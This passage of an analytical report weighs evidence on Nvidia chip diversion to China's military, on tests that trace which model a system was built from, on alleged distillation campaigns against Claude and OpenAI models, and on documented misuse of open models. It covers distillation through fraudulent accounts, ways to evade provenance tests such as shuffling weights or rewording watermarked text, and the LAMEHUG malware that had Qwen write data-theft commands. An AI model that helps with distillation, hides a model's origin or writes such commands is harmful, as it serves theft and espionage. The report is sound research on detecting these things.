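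Northwestern Polytechnical University's H200s cannot be old stock, because the United States has never let Nvidia sell that chip freely in China. The university, another of the Seven Sons, works on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes two contracts from January that gave its cybersecurity school access to servers with eight H200s each for seven months. On 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). If the suppliers had the servers running in China by then, the chips had probably arrived unlawfully, but the records contain little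 about where the servers were, and the university may instead have had remote access to servers abroad.

The university also bought chips outright. Its management school paid 874,700 yuan for two H200s in October, and CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reports that the cybersecurity school paid 796,000 yuan for another two in September. Both purchase notices have since disappeared from the university's website. Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing an award, which makes delivery likely. But EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) notes that the October notice does not confirm delivery or the chips' origin.

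*Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (The Wire China, July 2026) compared Nvidia's public directory of more than 120 Chinese partners with WireScreen's procurement database. At least 23 partners had won contracts since 2022 from organisations on the Entity List, subsidiaries of sanctioned defence contractors, or buyers that had concealed their names, which generally means a sensitive state body. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan ($250,000).

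These awards are weak evidence of diversion. Some tenders asked for Nvidia chips or matching specifications, but the records do not establish that every deal included Nvidia chips. One partner, Shandong Yiran, told The Wire China that none of its military contracts included them. Chinese companies can also lawfully sell some Nvidia products to listed universities if the products are made abroad and fall below the technical limits.

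The study is more useful on supplier knowledge. SinoInfo, an authorised reseller, posts on its website a letter from an Nvidia executive approving it to sell data-centre products, subject to restrictions on end users. Just below the letter, it lists two state-owned missile makers as partners. Nvidia did not answer questions about how it had vetted SinoInfo, and says companies can join its partner network without receiving products from Nvidia. The American definition of knowledge includes deliberately avoiding the facts, so this public list would matter if restricted chips turned up at either missile maker, though nobody has published evidence that they have.

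### What buyers have done with the chips

Most of the evidence about weapons research comes from documents in which buyers state a purpose. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed thousands of PLA documents in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In May 2025 a military laboratory requested sixteen H100s for modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, work that could help predict how an aircraft appears to radar or heat sensors. The request is good evidence of the intended use, but it doesn't show that the laboratory received or used the chips. An institute at Northwestern Polytechnical University rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. The university's specialities suggest the work was for aircraft or missiles, though engineers run the same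 simulations for bridges and pumps.

The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*, a summary of a 2024 New York Times investigation, reports that state organisations bought banned chips that were used for research on nuclear weapons, torpedoes and stealth fighters. C4ADS (2024), which helped with that investigation, identified twelve state-affiliated buyers by searching more than 100,000 procurement documents. Such documents show who bought the chips, but researchers usually have to infer from a buyer's other work which weapon a purchase was for.

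The software a buyer requires is sometimes better evidence of how chips will be used than the buyer's identity. In January 2024 a military cyber unit in Beijing sought four servers with A100s and required that they run hashcat, a program that recovers passwords by trying huge numbers of guesses. Costello infers that the unit wanted to break into protected accounts. That is the most likely explanation, but security staff also use hashcat to find weak passwords on their own networks.

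The public evidence linking individual chips to surveillance is thinner. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists a facial-recognition server that Minzu University of China, which specialises in ethnic minorities, bought for "smart classrooms". C4ADS considers the purchase concerning because the Chinese authorities have used facial recognition to repress minorities. The contract documents the purchase, but the connection to repression is inferred, and the entry does not name a chip. C4ADS also says that advanced chips power the surveillance of minorities and dissidents, citing its own study of data centres in the Uyghur region. To tie diverted chips to that surveillance, investigators would need a delivery record from one of those data centres and evidence of the software running there.

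Ukrainian military intelligence says it took a Jetson Orin from a Russian cruise missile, but physical finds like this involve a different class of product. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* (2025) describes comparable documentary evidence from China, a PLA unit's request for a Jetson module for a 33-pound robot dog. The unit later withdrew the request. American controls on sales to China have never covered Nvidia's lower-end hardware, so finding a Jetson in a Chinese robot would not by itself prove that anyone had evaded them.

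The best-documented use of powerful American chips in China is training commercial models. The AI company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell in China until October 2023. If that account is complete, the training required no diversion. McFaul and Bresnick found units of the People's Liberation Army seeking systems built on DeepSeek's models, so American chips sold lawfully to a civilian company may have helped the military.

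*Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports on a letter from John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China. Moolenaar says that documents from Nvidia show it gave DeepSeek extensive technical help. This is his interpretation of the documents. The Chinese military's later use of the models does not establish that Nvidia expected it when it helped DeepSeek.

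### Why use is hard to prove

A tender describes a buyer's plans at the time, but servers run for years and their use can change. The cybersecurity school that rented H200s specified fine-tuning AI models, meaning further training of an existing model for a narrower task. It could have used the same machines to adapt a model to detect intrusions or to write attack code.

Renting also lets an organization use chips it does not possess. The university rented eight H200s for seven months for about 441,000 yuan, roughly the price of one H200 in the October purchase. WireScreen found a much larger contract, in which the PLA's logistics force agreed to pay Paratera, a commercial provider, 20 million yuan for computing time. One Chinese academic tender from this year priced an H800 at 10 yuan an hour. At that rate, the contract would buy two million chip-hours, enough to run about 230 chips continuously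 for a year. Military jobs would run on a civilian company's hardware, and no chips would be shipped to a military address.

Military and civilian researchers also share institutions. A Beihang graduate who now teaches in the United States told The Wire China that the university certainly had military contracts, but that they were a "small amount" of its work. If he is right, most chips at Beihang are used for ordinary research, and the university's place on the Entity List is weak evidence that any particular chip there is used for military work. But its defence researchers can use the same servers, and a log that records only the account holder may not show who the work is for.

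Investigators cannot reliably tell from a model's weights which chips it was trained on. A developer can train a model on Nvidia chips and run it on Huawei chips, or switch from one to the other partway through training. Investigators therefore rely on what developers disclose, and a Chinese company that has used smuggled chips has good reason to mention only the ones it obtained legally.

### Whether China's military could manage without them

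Nvidia says the PLA does not need its chips. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far above the numbers in the tenders. Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and the company also points to the lack of support for restricted chips. Some independent evidence supports Nvidia's position. McFaul and Bresnick found that many PLA documents require domestic technology, and the Times cites an analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, a policy group, of military contracts in which Huawei's chips were a selling point.

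Critics reply that a military with adequate chips of its own would hardly have kept asking for Nvidia's until 2025. Even buyers that specify domestic chips may be seeking Nvidia's. Live in the Future describes a second Jamestown study, which found Chinese universities asking for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory, which only Nvidia's H200 had. WireScreen found military units seeking Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands.

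Prices also suggest that buyers prefer American chips. Northwestern Polytechnical paid more than $60,000 for each H200 in October, and other buyers pay a premium for smuggled chips. Buyers may prefer American chips for their speed, or because engineers would have to adapt years of software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to run on a Chinese chip. The premium measures how much a buyer would pay to avoid switching, but it does not show that switching would have stopped the work.

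The performance gap matters less for small purchases than critics suggest. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in November 2026 that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip company, still lag behind American designers, and that there is a significant gap in available computing power, mainly because of US controls (UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026)). But if a Chinese chip did the laboratory's radar modelling at half the speed of an H100, the laboratory could replace its sixteen H100s with thirty-two Chinese chips, a trivial order for an industry that Nvidia says has millions to spare.

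Rizzo's comparison with 100,000-chip systems has the opposite weakness, because systems that large train or serve the most advanced models, while password cracking, engineering simulation and fine-tuning need far fewer chips. Thubron, in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*, summarises a Bloomberg review of more than 25 military-linked universities and laboratories, many of which sought a single eight-chip server or rented time. Analysts told Bloomberg that even this much could help researchers adapt open-weight models for cyber operations or autonomous weapons. Nvidia has also understated the demand by describing the purchases as "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". Even if each of the 322 records naming the four restricted models was for only one chip, the requests would total several hundred, though relisted tenders would lower that total and nobody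 knows how many chips arrived.

The argument that American chips matter is stronger for commercial models, because training them takes thousands of chips at once. The Wire China cites Epoch's finding that over 90% of 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's commercial laboratories would also slow the PLA, which adopts their models. How much it would slow the PLA depends on how good the alternatives are, including open-weight models from other countries.

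The failed tenders may be the best evidence available. Costello found that the controls slowed purchases by the PLA, which took about a year to adapt, partly by finding new suppliers and partly by lowering its technical requirements. The delay suggests that Chinese chips were not a ready substitute in 2022 and 2023, though the lower requirements suggest that some units could do their work with less capable chips. Huawei's chips have improved since, so these findings may not apply to a chip diverted in 2026.

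Researchers could test this by tracking what happened after each failed tender. If most units bought Chinese chips within a few months and kept their projects on schedule, Nvidia would be largely right about direct military purchases. If they waited, cancelled or rented American chips instead, the critics would be right. Engineers could also run hashcat and standard fluid-dynamics programs on Nvidia and Huawei chips and compare the time and cost of each job, including the work of adapting the software. For commercial models, the decisive records are the training logs, which would show how many American chips each developer used and for how long. Those logs belong to the developers and the data centres that rent to them.

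## How to tell which model a system was built from

Developers keep their training logs private, so an investigator who suspects that a company built its system on someone else's model usually has to examine the system itself. The police may have a laptop containing the system's weights, but more often the investigator can only query the system through a website or app.

The system could be related to the original model in three ways. It may run a copy of the original weights under another name. It may run a descendant, made by fine-tuning the original, averaging its weights with another model's (merging) or shrinking it (compression). Or it may run a student, a separate model trained on the original's answers (distillation). A copy or descendant of a closed model implies that somebody obtained the weights, probably by theft. A developer needs only access to the original's answers to train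 a student. Because a student has its own weights, methods that detect copies and descendants can miss it.

### Comparing the weights

If the suspect weights are an exact copy, comparing the two files will show it. Descendants are harder to identify because fine-tuning changes almost every number. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses a property that fine-tuning leaves largely intact. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, and their order within the layer has no effect on the answers. Training starts from random numbers, which determine which unit ends up with each job. Unit 17 in one model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 17 in an independently trained model than any other unit there. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in their places. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar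 unit in the other and checks whether the pairs fall in the original order. If they do, the two models began from the same weights.

The researchers tried this on 21 models with the architecture of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The test detected all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, whose makers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third as many as Meta originally used. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

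Someone hiding a model's origin could defeat this version by shuffling the units, which leaves the answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues wrote a second test that first matches units by how they respond to the same inputs. It also works on models with different architectures, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused in a smaller model. However, it has no mathematical guarantee on false alarms. Its results for 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, while related pairs scored close to 0. But 141 pairs can confirm a false-alarm rate only down to about 1%, so an expert who told a court that a match had a one-in-a-million chance of being accidental would be extrapolating.

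Both tests need the weights of both models, so the owner of a closed system would have to hand over its weights, perhaps to a court-appointed expert. A match does not show which model came first or whether both were built from a third, so investigators need release dates and training records to determine that. The tests also classify a model trained on another model's outputs as independent, because its weights started from their own random values.

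### Planted fingerprints

Before releasing a model, a developer can train it to give a set response to a secret prompt. The developer can later send that prompt to a suspect system and look for the response, which requires no access to the weights. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* and reported that this fingerprint persisted through extensive fine-tuning and did not harm the model's other abilities.

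If the response is strange enough, an accidental match is very unlikely. For example, an unrelated model would almost never produce ten words that the owner had picked at random from a list of 50,000. A more realistic risk is that an owner searches a suspect's answers for something odd and falsely claims to have planted it. The owner can rule this out by depositing the prompt and response with a third party before releasing the model. The deposit date also helps show whose fingerprint came first if a thief has added its own.

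The absence of the response proves little, because later training may have removed it or the service may block unusual prompts. Revealing a fingerprint in court lets anyone filter out its prompt, so owners need to plant several. A supplier could also give each recipient a different one. A student model, trained on another model's outputs, normally lacks that model's fingerprint, because the student's developer would have had no reason to send the original model the secret prompt.

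### Agreement between answers

For models without a planted fingerprint, investigators can compare ordinary answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the suspect model and its supposed parent the same unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and record the next word each model produces. They do the same with control models, which are similar in purpose to the parent but known to be unrelated to the suspect. They conclude that the suspect descends from the parent only if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with any control.

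Suppose an investigator uses 100 sentences. Unrelated models match the suspect's next word on 20 of them, and the supposed parent matches it on 45. If unrelated models agree 20% of the time, the number of matches has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. The parent's 25 extra matches are then about six standard deviations, which an unrelated model would reach about once in 70 million tries. But the 20% is itself an estimate. If it also comes from only 100 sentences, a test that allows for errors in both figures puts the excess at just under four standard deviations, which is still strong evidence.

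The calculation depends on the assumption that unrelated models agree 20% of the time. Two developers who train on much of the same public text will produce models that agree more often, even if neither copied the other. The table shows how the strength of the evidence changes if the true rate for unrelated models is higher than 20%.

| Matches expected from an unrelated model | Standard deviation | Excess when the parent matches 45 | Chance of 45 or more matches |
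|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 4.0 | 6.3 standard deviations | About 1 in 70 million |
| 33 of 100 | 4.7 | 2.6 standard deviations | Under 1 in 100 |
| 40 of 100 | 4.9 | 1.0 standard deviation | Nearly 1 in 5 |
| 64 of 100 | 4.8 | None | Almost certain |

The figures of 33 and 64 are the average and maximum percentage agreement that Nikolić and colleagues measured between small models they classed as separately trained. One of the pairs at 64% was OpenAI's GPT-2 Large and a version of GPT-2 that Nvidia had trained separately on similar web text. An investigator who did not know this could have accused Nvidia of copying.

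Testing more sentences does not correct for agreement caused by shared training data. If shared data makes the true agreement 45% where the controls suggest 40%, an investigator with 1,000 sentences will find an excess of more than three standard deviations and may wrongly conclude that the suspect was built from the other model. Nikolić and colleagues saw this effect, with the share of correct accusations falling as they added prompts. Better controls do help, and should include models from the same years, in the same languages and with the same specialities as the suspect, ideally with some known to have been trained on the same data.

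The researchers tested the method on two collections totaling more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct, and it identified 80% to 90% of the descendants. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of positive results that were correct fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other.

These percentages are not false-positive rates, which measure how often the test matches an unrelated model to a parent. In the larger collection, a run with 2,000 prompts identified 77% of the 383 descendants, and 92% of its matches were correct, which means about 295 correct matches and 26 wrong ones. If all 26 involved the 148 models with no known parent, the false-positive rate was about one in six. The true rate is probably lower, because some of the errors will have been descendants matched with the wrong parent. The researchers also inferred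 some family relationships from model names and descriptions, so their reference list may contain mistakes. For example, it lists Sailor-0.5B and Qwen1.5-0.5B as separately trained, although Sailor's makers built it by training a Qwen1.5 model further.

When the researchers named the suspected parent in advance, almost every accusation was correct. But they drew the false parents at random. In a real dispute, the accuser names a model because it resembles the suspect, so an innocent suspect will be harder to clear. The study also tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters (weights), while the leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more.

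*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that lists possible parent models instead of naming just one, with a chosen probability that the list includes all the true parents. If the list has two names, the evidence cannot distinguish between them. The guarantee covers only the candidates the investigator included, so a private model could still be the real parent.

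*Stemma* (2026) compares decision regions, which are groups of inputs that a model answers in the same way. Models built from another model tend to inherit the fine detail of its regions, which independently trained models are less likely to reproduce. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes small changes to each prompt and checks whether both models' answers shift in the same direction. It did better than earlier methods of its kind on LeaFBench, a public benchmark. The method is promising, but a court would need to know how often it would wrongly implicate the developer of a new, much larger model, and a benchmark ranking doesn't show that.

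### Which model a service is running

A customer or regulator may instead want to know whether a service runs the model it advertises. The investigator sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy, then measures the distance between the two sets of answers. To estimate the distance that chance alone would produce, the investigator repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and measures again. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists this comparison among the ways to identify a model from its answers alone. The paper also reports that methods which inspect the weights of text models often fail on models that also handle images, so error rates from one kind of model may not apply to another.

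Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta released. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because a provider may have compressed the model to save money.

If the service doesn't advertise any particular model, the investigator needs a method that picks the most likely one from a list. *AdaptPrint* (2026) describes one for services that investigators can only query, and *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) tests another on 19 models, including several versions each of Llama and Qwen. Choosing among 19 known models is easier than handling a model that isn't on the list. Asking the system for its name is unreliable, because a model may give the name of another company's product if its developer trained it on web pages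 that contained that product's answers.

### Traces of distillation

Agreement tests work least well on student models, because two developers may both have trained on answers that other people posted online. A provider can prepare better evidence by watermarking its answers. For each word, the provider's software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in two and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words. Ordinary text of 1,000 words would contain about 500 of them, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 560 would be nearly four standard deviations above average.

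A student may pick up this preference from its teacher's answers. Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues showed this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), detecting training on watermarked text with a chance of error below 1 in 100,000 even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The provider has to apply the watermark before distillation, and the student's developer can weaken the trace by rewording the answers or mixing them with other text.

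Even a clear trace doesn't show how the developer got the answers. The developer may have queried the provider through false accounts, bought conversations from other customers, or collected web text that happened to contain watermarked answers. The trace could also come through another developer's model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot to generate early training data for its own model. If Moonshot's model carried traces of a third company's watermark, Thinking Machines' model might carry them too.

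### How later changes weaken each method

The results above show how weight comparison and planted fingerprints hold up under fine-tuning. Most of the other entries in the table are expectations based on how each method works.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Fine-tuning | Merging | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | Weights of both models | Little effect, even after long further training | Weaker match with each parent | Works on the parts that remain |
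| Planted fingerprint | Answers and the secret prompt | May erase the response | May dilute the response | Heavy compression may garble it |
| Agreement test | Answers from suspect, parent and controls | Lowers agreement | Divides agreement among the parents | Little effect if light |
| Service test | Many answers and a reference copy | Appears as a mismatch | Appears as a mismatch | May appear as a mismatch |
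| Watermark trace | Answers and the provider's key | Fades with unmarked training text | Fades | Probably little effect |

Apart from the service test, these changes mostly cause investigators to miss a true relationship and seldom lead them to accuse an unrelated model. A strong match is therefore better evidence that one model was built from another than a failure to find a link is that it was not. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) also lists fine-tuning, merging and distillation among the changes that weaken methods based on a model's internal responses. Nikolić and colleagues mainly tested models whose makers were not trying to hide anything, so their detection rates would probably be lower against makers who were.

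### Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub claiming that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reports that the paper gave a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameters, the weights that control how a model relates words to one another. The paper also cited a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

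Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab said it had followed the relevant standards when using other developers' open-source code (Yicai, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The HonestAGI paper later disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survives, according to The Decoder.

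The copyright line is good evidence that Huawei reused Qwen code, which Huawei more or less admits. It is very weak evidence of where the weights came from, because a developer can use borrowed code to run a model it trained from scratch.

The 0.927 correlation is between the overall distributions of the two models' weights, which is much less specific evidence than a match between individual units. Independently trained models with similar designs and training recipes could also have similar distributions. Judging the figure requires knowing how often independently trained pairs score above 0.9. The claim is strong if one pair in a thousand does, but weak if one in ten does. Because both models were open-weight, any well-equipped laboratory could have run the second test by Zhu and colleagues, which matches units across different architectures. The evidence HonestAGI and Huawei published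 neither proves nor rules out descent from Qwen.

Alibaba had published Qwen-2.5 14B under a licence that allows people to modify it, so the dispute was mainly about credit and Huawei's chips. Huawei presented Pangu Pro MoE as the first large model of its kind built entirely on its own Ascend chips. If Huawei had started from Qwen's weights, the model would be weaker evidence that a Chinese developer can do without Nvidia's chips.

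### The distillation allegations of 2026

American companies have based their distillation claims on evidence from customer accounts. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, matching observations by other firms. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details of the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It published one sample prompt, which it had written to resemble the real ones, but no logs that an outsider could check.

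Anthropic's later figures are much larger. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak, the average account sent a request roughly every 100 seconds. No person could keep up that rate, but many lawful automated customers do, so it needs support from other signs of coordination. In February, accounts averaged under 700 exchanges over the whole period, which is unremarkable for a single account.

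In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which names six companies and the American models that each allegedly distilled. The agencies may hold evidence they cannot publish, but some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek had released both V3 and R1 by early 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the advisory gives.

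OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI connected more than 15,000 users to a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot. The same article covers a later claim, based largely on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, to train their newest models.

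Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the accusation against it in June, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common industry practice and that the accusations were meant to hold China back. The Chinese government has also rejected the American claims. None of these replies addresses the account evidence in detail, which would be difficult while the logs remain private.

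If the logs are as Anthropic and OpenAI describe them, they are good evidence of who collected the answers. They are weaker evidence that a company trained a model on those answers, and they don't show how much the training helped. Anthropic's case against MiniMax comes closest to showing training, because Anthropic says it watched the campaign before MiniMax released its model and that the timing matched MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

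Outsiders could test that account. If MiniMax trained on the answers, its next model should agree with the newer Claude more than its previous model did, and this increase should be larger than any increase in agreement with American models that MiniMax did not distill. Training on public web text would probably raise agreement with all the popular American models, so it would not easily explain a rise confined to Claude. But Claude's answers also spread across the web, so the researchers would need control models from developers that nobody suspects of distillation.

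The tests would have to run on published weights where possible, because a developer's online service may behave differently. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' live conversations through Claude and kept the responses as training data. If so, an investigator who tested either company's service at the time might have received Claude's answers. A match with Claude would then have been evidence of which model answered, but not of how the company had trained its own.

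Account records would also miss a developer that bought logs of other people's conversations with an American model, which Tom's Hardware says foreign buyers have been doing. The original customers may have had legitimate accounts and shown no unusual behaviour. If the American company had watermarked the model's answers, a watermark trace could still show that the developer had trained on them, but not who had sold the logs.

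## What documented cases show about misuse of released models

Anthropic could accuse customers of distillation because the provider of a hosted model has its customers' prompts, payment records and internet addresses. A developer gets no such records when someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Investigators then depend on research papers, tenders, seized computers, malicious code that names the model, or output they can trace to it with the tests described above.

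When a model's weights are public, release and supplier knowledge vary little from case to case, but the evidence on the other four links in a claim of misuse varies a good deal.

| Case | Recipient | Use | Effect | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, built on Llama (2024) | Named in the paper | Research shown, service not | None shown | Other models available |
| Chinese military tenders naming DeepSeek (2025) | Named units and contractors | Intended | None shown | Other models available |
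| LAMEHUG malware, calling Qwen (2025) | Russian hackers, moderate confidence | Shown by the code | Theft of files, extent unpublished | Attackers could have written the commands |
| Child-abuse images from Stable Diffusion | Known if police seize a computer | Shown by the images | The images are the harm | Slower, with more skill |
| Espionage through Claude (2025) | Chinese state group, by Anthropic's account | Shown by private logs | A few organisations breached | Probably slower, not measured |
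| Mali surveillance platform (2026) | Likely a consultant to state intelligence | Construction shown by private logs | No victim identified | Unknown |

### Papers and tenders

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a model they had built to gather and process military intelligence. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, report that two of the researchers' three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research body. The team had fine-tuned Meta's Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue. The researchers' paper is strong evidence of who used which model, because they signed it and had no obvious reason to credit an American company falsely. They did not say whether any unit had put ChatBIT into service. They claimed that it beat models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they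 measured this.

It is uncertain which Llama model the ChatBIT team used. Pomfret and Pang identify it as Llama 2 13B and date its release to February 2023, while Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, names Llama 13B. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July, so the date fits Haver's version. The difference matters for diversion because anyone could download Llama 2, under terms that forbade military use, whereas Meta gave the first Llama only to researchers it approved. Somebody leaked the first Llama's weights within days, so if the team used that version, it may have worked from a leaked copy. Meta said any PLA use of its models was unauthorised, which would be true of either version.

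Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, doubted that the researchers had achieved much. She called their 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That comparison is misleading because Llama had already been trained on at least a trillion tokens, and fine-tuning normally needs far less data. She may still be right that ChatBIT could do little that Llama could not, but nobody outside the team has published a test of it.

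Procurement records from 2025 mostly name Chinese models. Reuters found DeepSeek's models in a dozen PLA tenders from that year and Alibaba's Qwen in only one, but could not verify all the tenders it had seen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) counts dozens of documents calling for DeepSeek, posted over six months on a platform that publishes about 25,000 notices a day. McFaul and Bresnick found a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. As with chips, neither a tender nor an award shows that anyone delivered the system.

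Military researchers' technical claims need checking too. Haver warns that people who develop or sell such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work. Some may not have used them at all. According to an article from a PLA artillery academy, summarised by Cheung and Lau, DeepSeek's R1 is too big for small drones and the "more compact" V3 is better suited, though prone to choosing targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek published R1 and V3 at the same size, 671 billion parameters. The researchers may have meant a smaller derivative, or may never have run either model.

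Whether PLA use of DeepSeek counts as misuse depends on who is judging. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that permits any use, so a PLA unit that runs it does not breach the developer's terms. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. Proof of the spokesperson's claim would show that DeepSeek knew about the military use, which a tender for a freely available model cannot show.

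### Malware that names its model

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's government cyber-response team, received reports of emails to government bodies from senders impersonating ministry officials. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attachments contained malware that the team named LAMEHUG. The malware sent built-in plain-language task descriptions to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and ran the commands that came back. According to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods, these one-line Windows commands collected system information and documents, which the malware then sent to the attackers' servers.

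The code is excellent evidence that the model was used, but the evidence of who used it is weaker. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that CERT-UA linked the attack with "moderate" confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. MITRE's catalogue lists APT28 as the user without that qualification. Google's security researchers later attributed the same malware to the group, which strengthens CERT-UA's initial attribution.

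The LAMEHUG malware called Qwen through Hugging Face, a company that stores open models and also runs them for users. Hugging Face could therefore have logged the requests, as the provider of a closed model could. If the attackers had downloaded the weights to their own server, they could have left Qwen's name out of the malware, and CERT-UA might never have learned which model wrote the commands.

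Qwen probably added little to the theft. The task descriptions were fixed in advance, and any competent programmer could have written the commands into the malware instead. Using the model may have helped hide the malware, because security software that searches files for known malicious commands would have found only descriptions of them. Nobody has published a comparison with a version that didn't use the model.

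### Child-abuse images

Images generated by a model can be both evidence of misuse and harmful in themselves. In 2023 analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child-abuse images, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. They examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Offenders mostly discussed using Stable Diffusion, an open image model first released in 2022, on their own computers. Some had trained versions of it on pictures of real victims.

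Police cannot tell who made the images from a count of them. They can find out by seizing a computer, but they need a reason to seize it. In May 2024 federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Steven Anderegg with producing obscene images of children, alleging that he had made thousands of pictures with Stable Diffusion and sent some to a 15-year-old boy. The investigation began with a report about his Instagram account. Police would probably not have looked for the pictures if none had been sent to anyone.

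This is also the documented misuse in which an open release most clearly made a difference. Before 2022, offenders could edit photographs by hand, but that took skill and time. The large hosted image services block such requests and can report the customers who make them. Stable Diffusion made realistic images quick to produce, and users could run it without a provider monitoring them.

### What a provider's logs add

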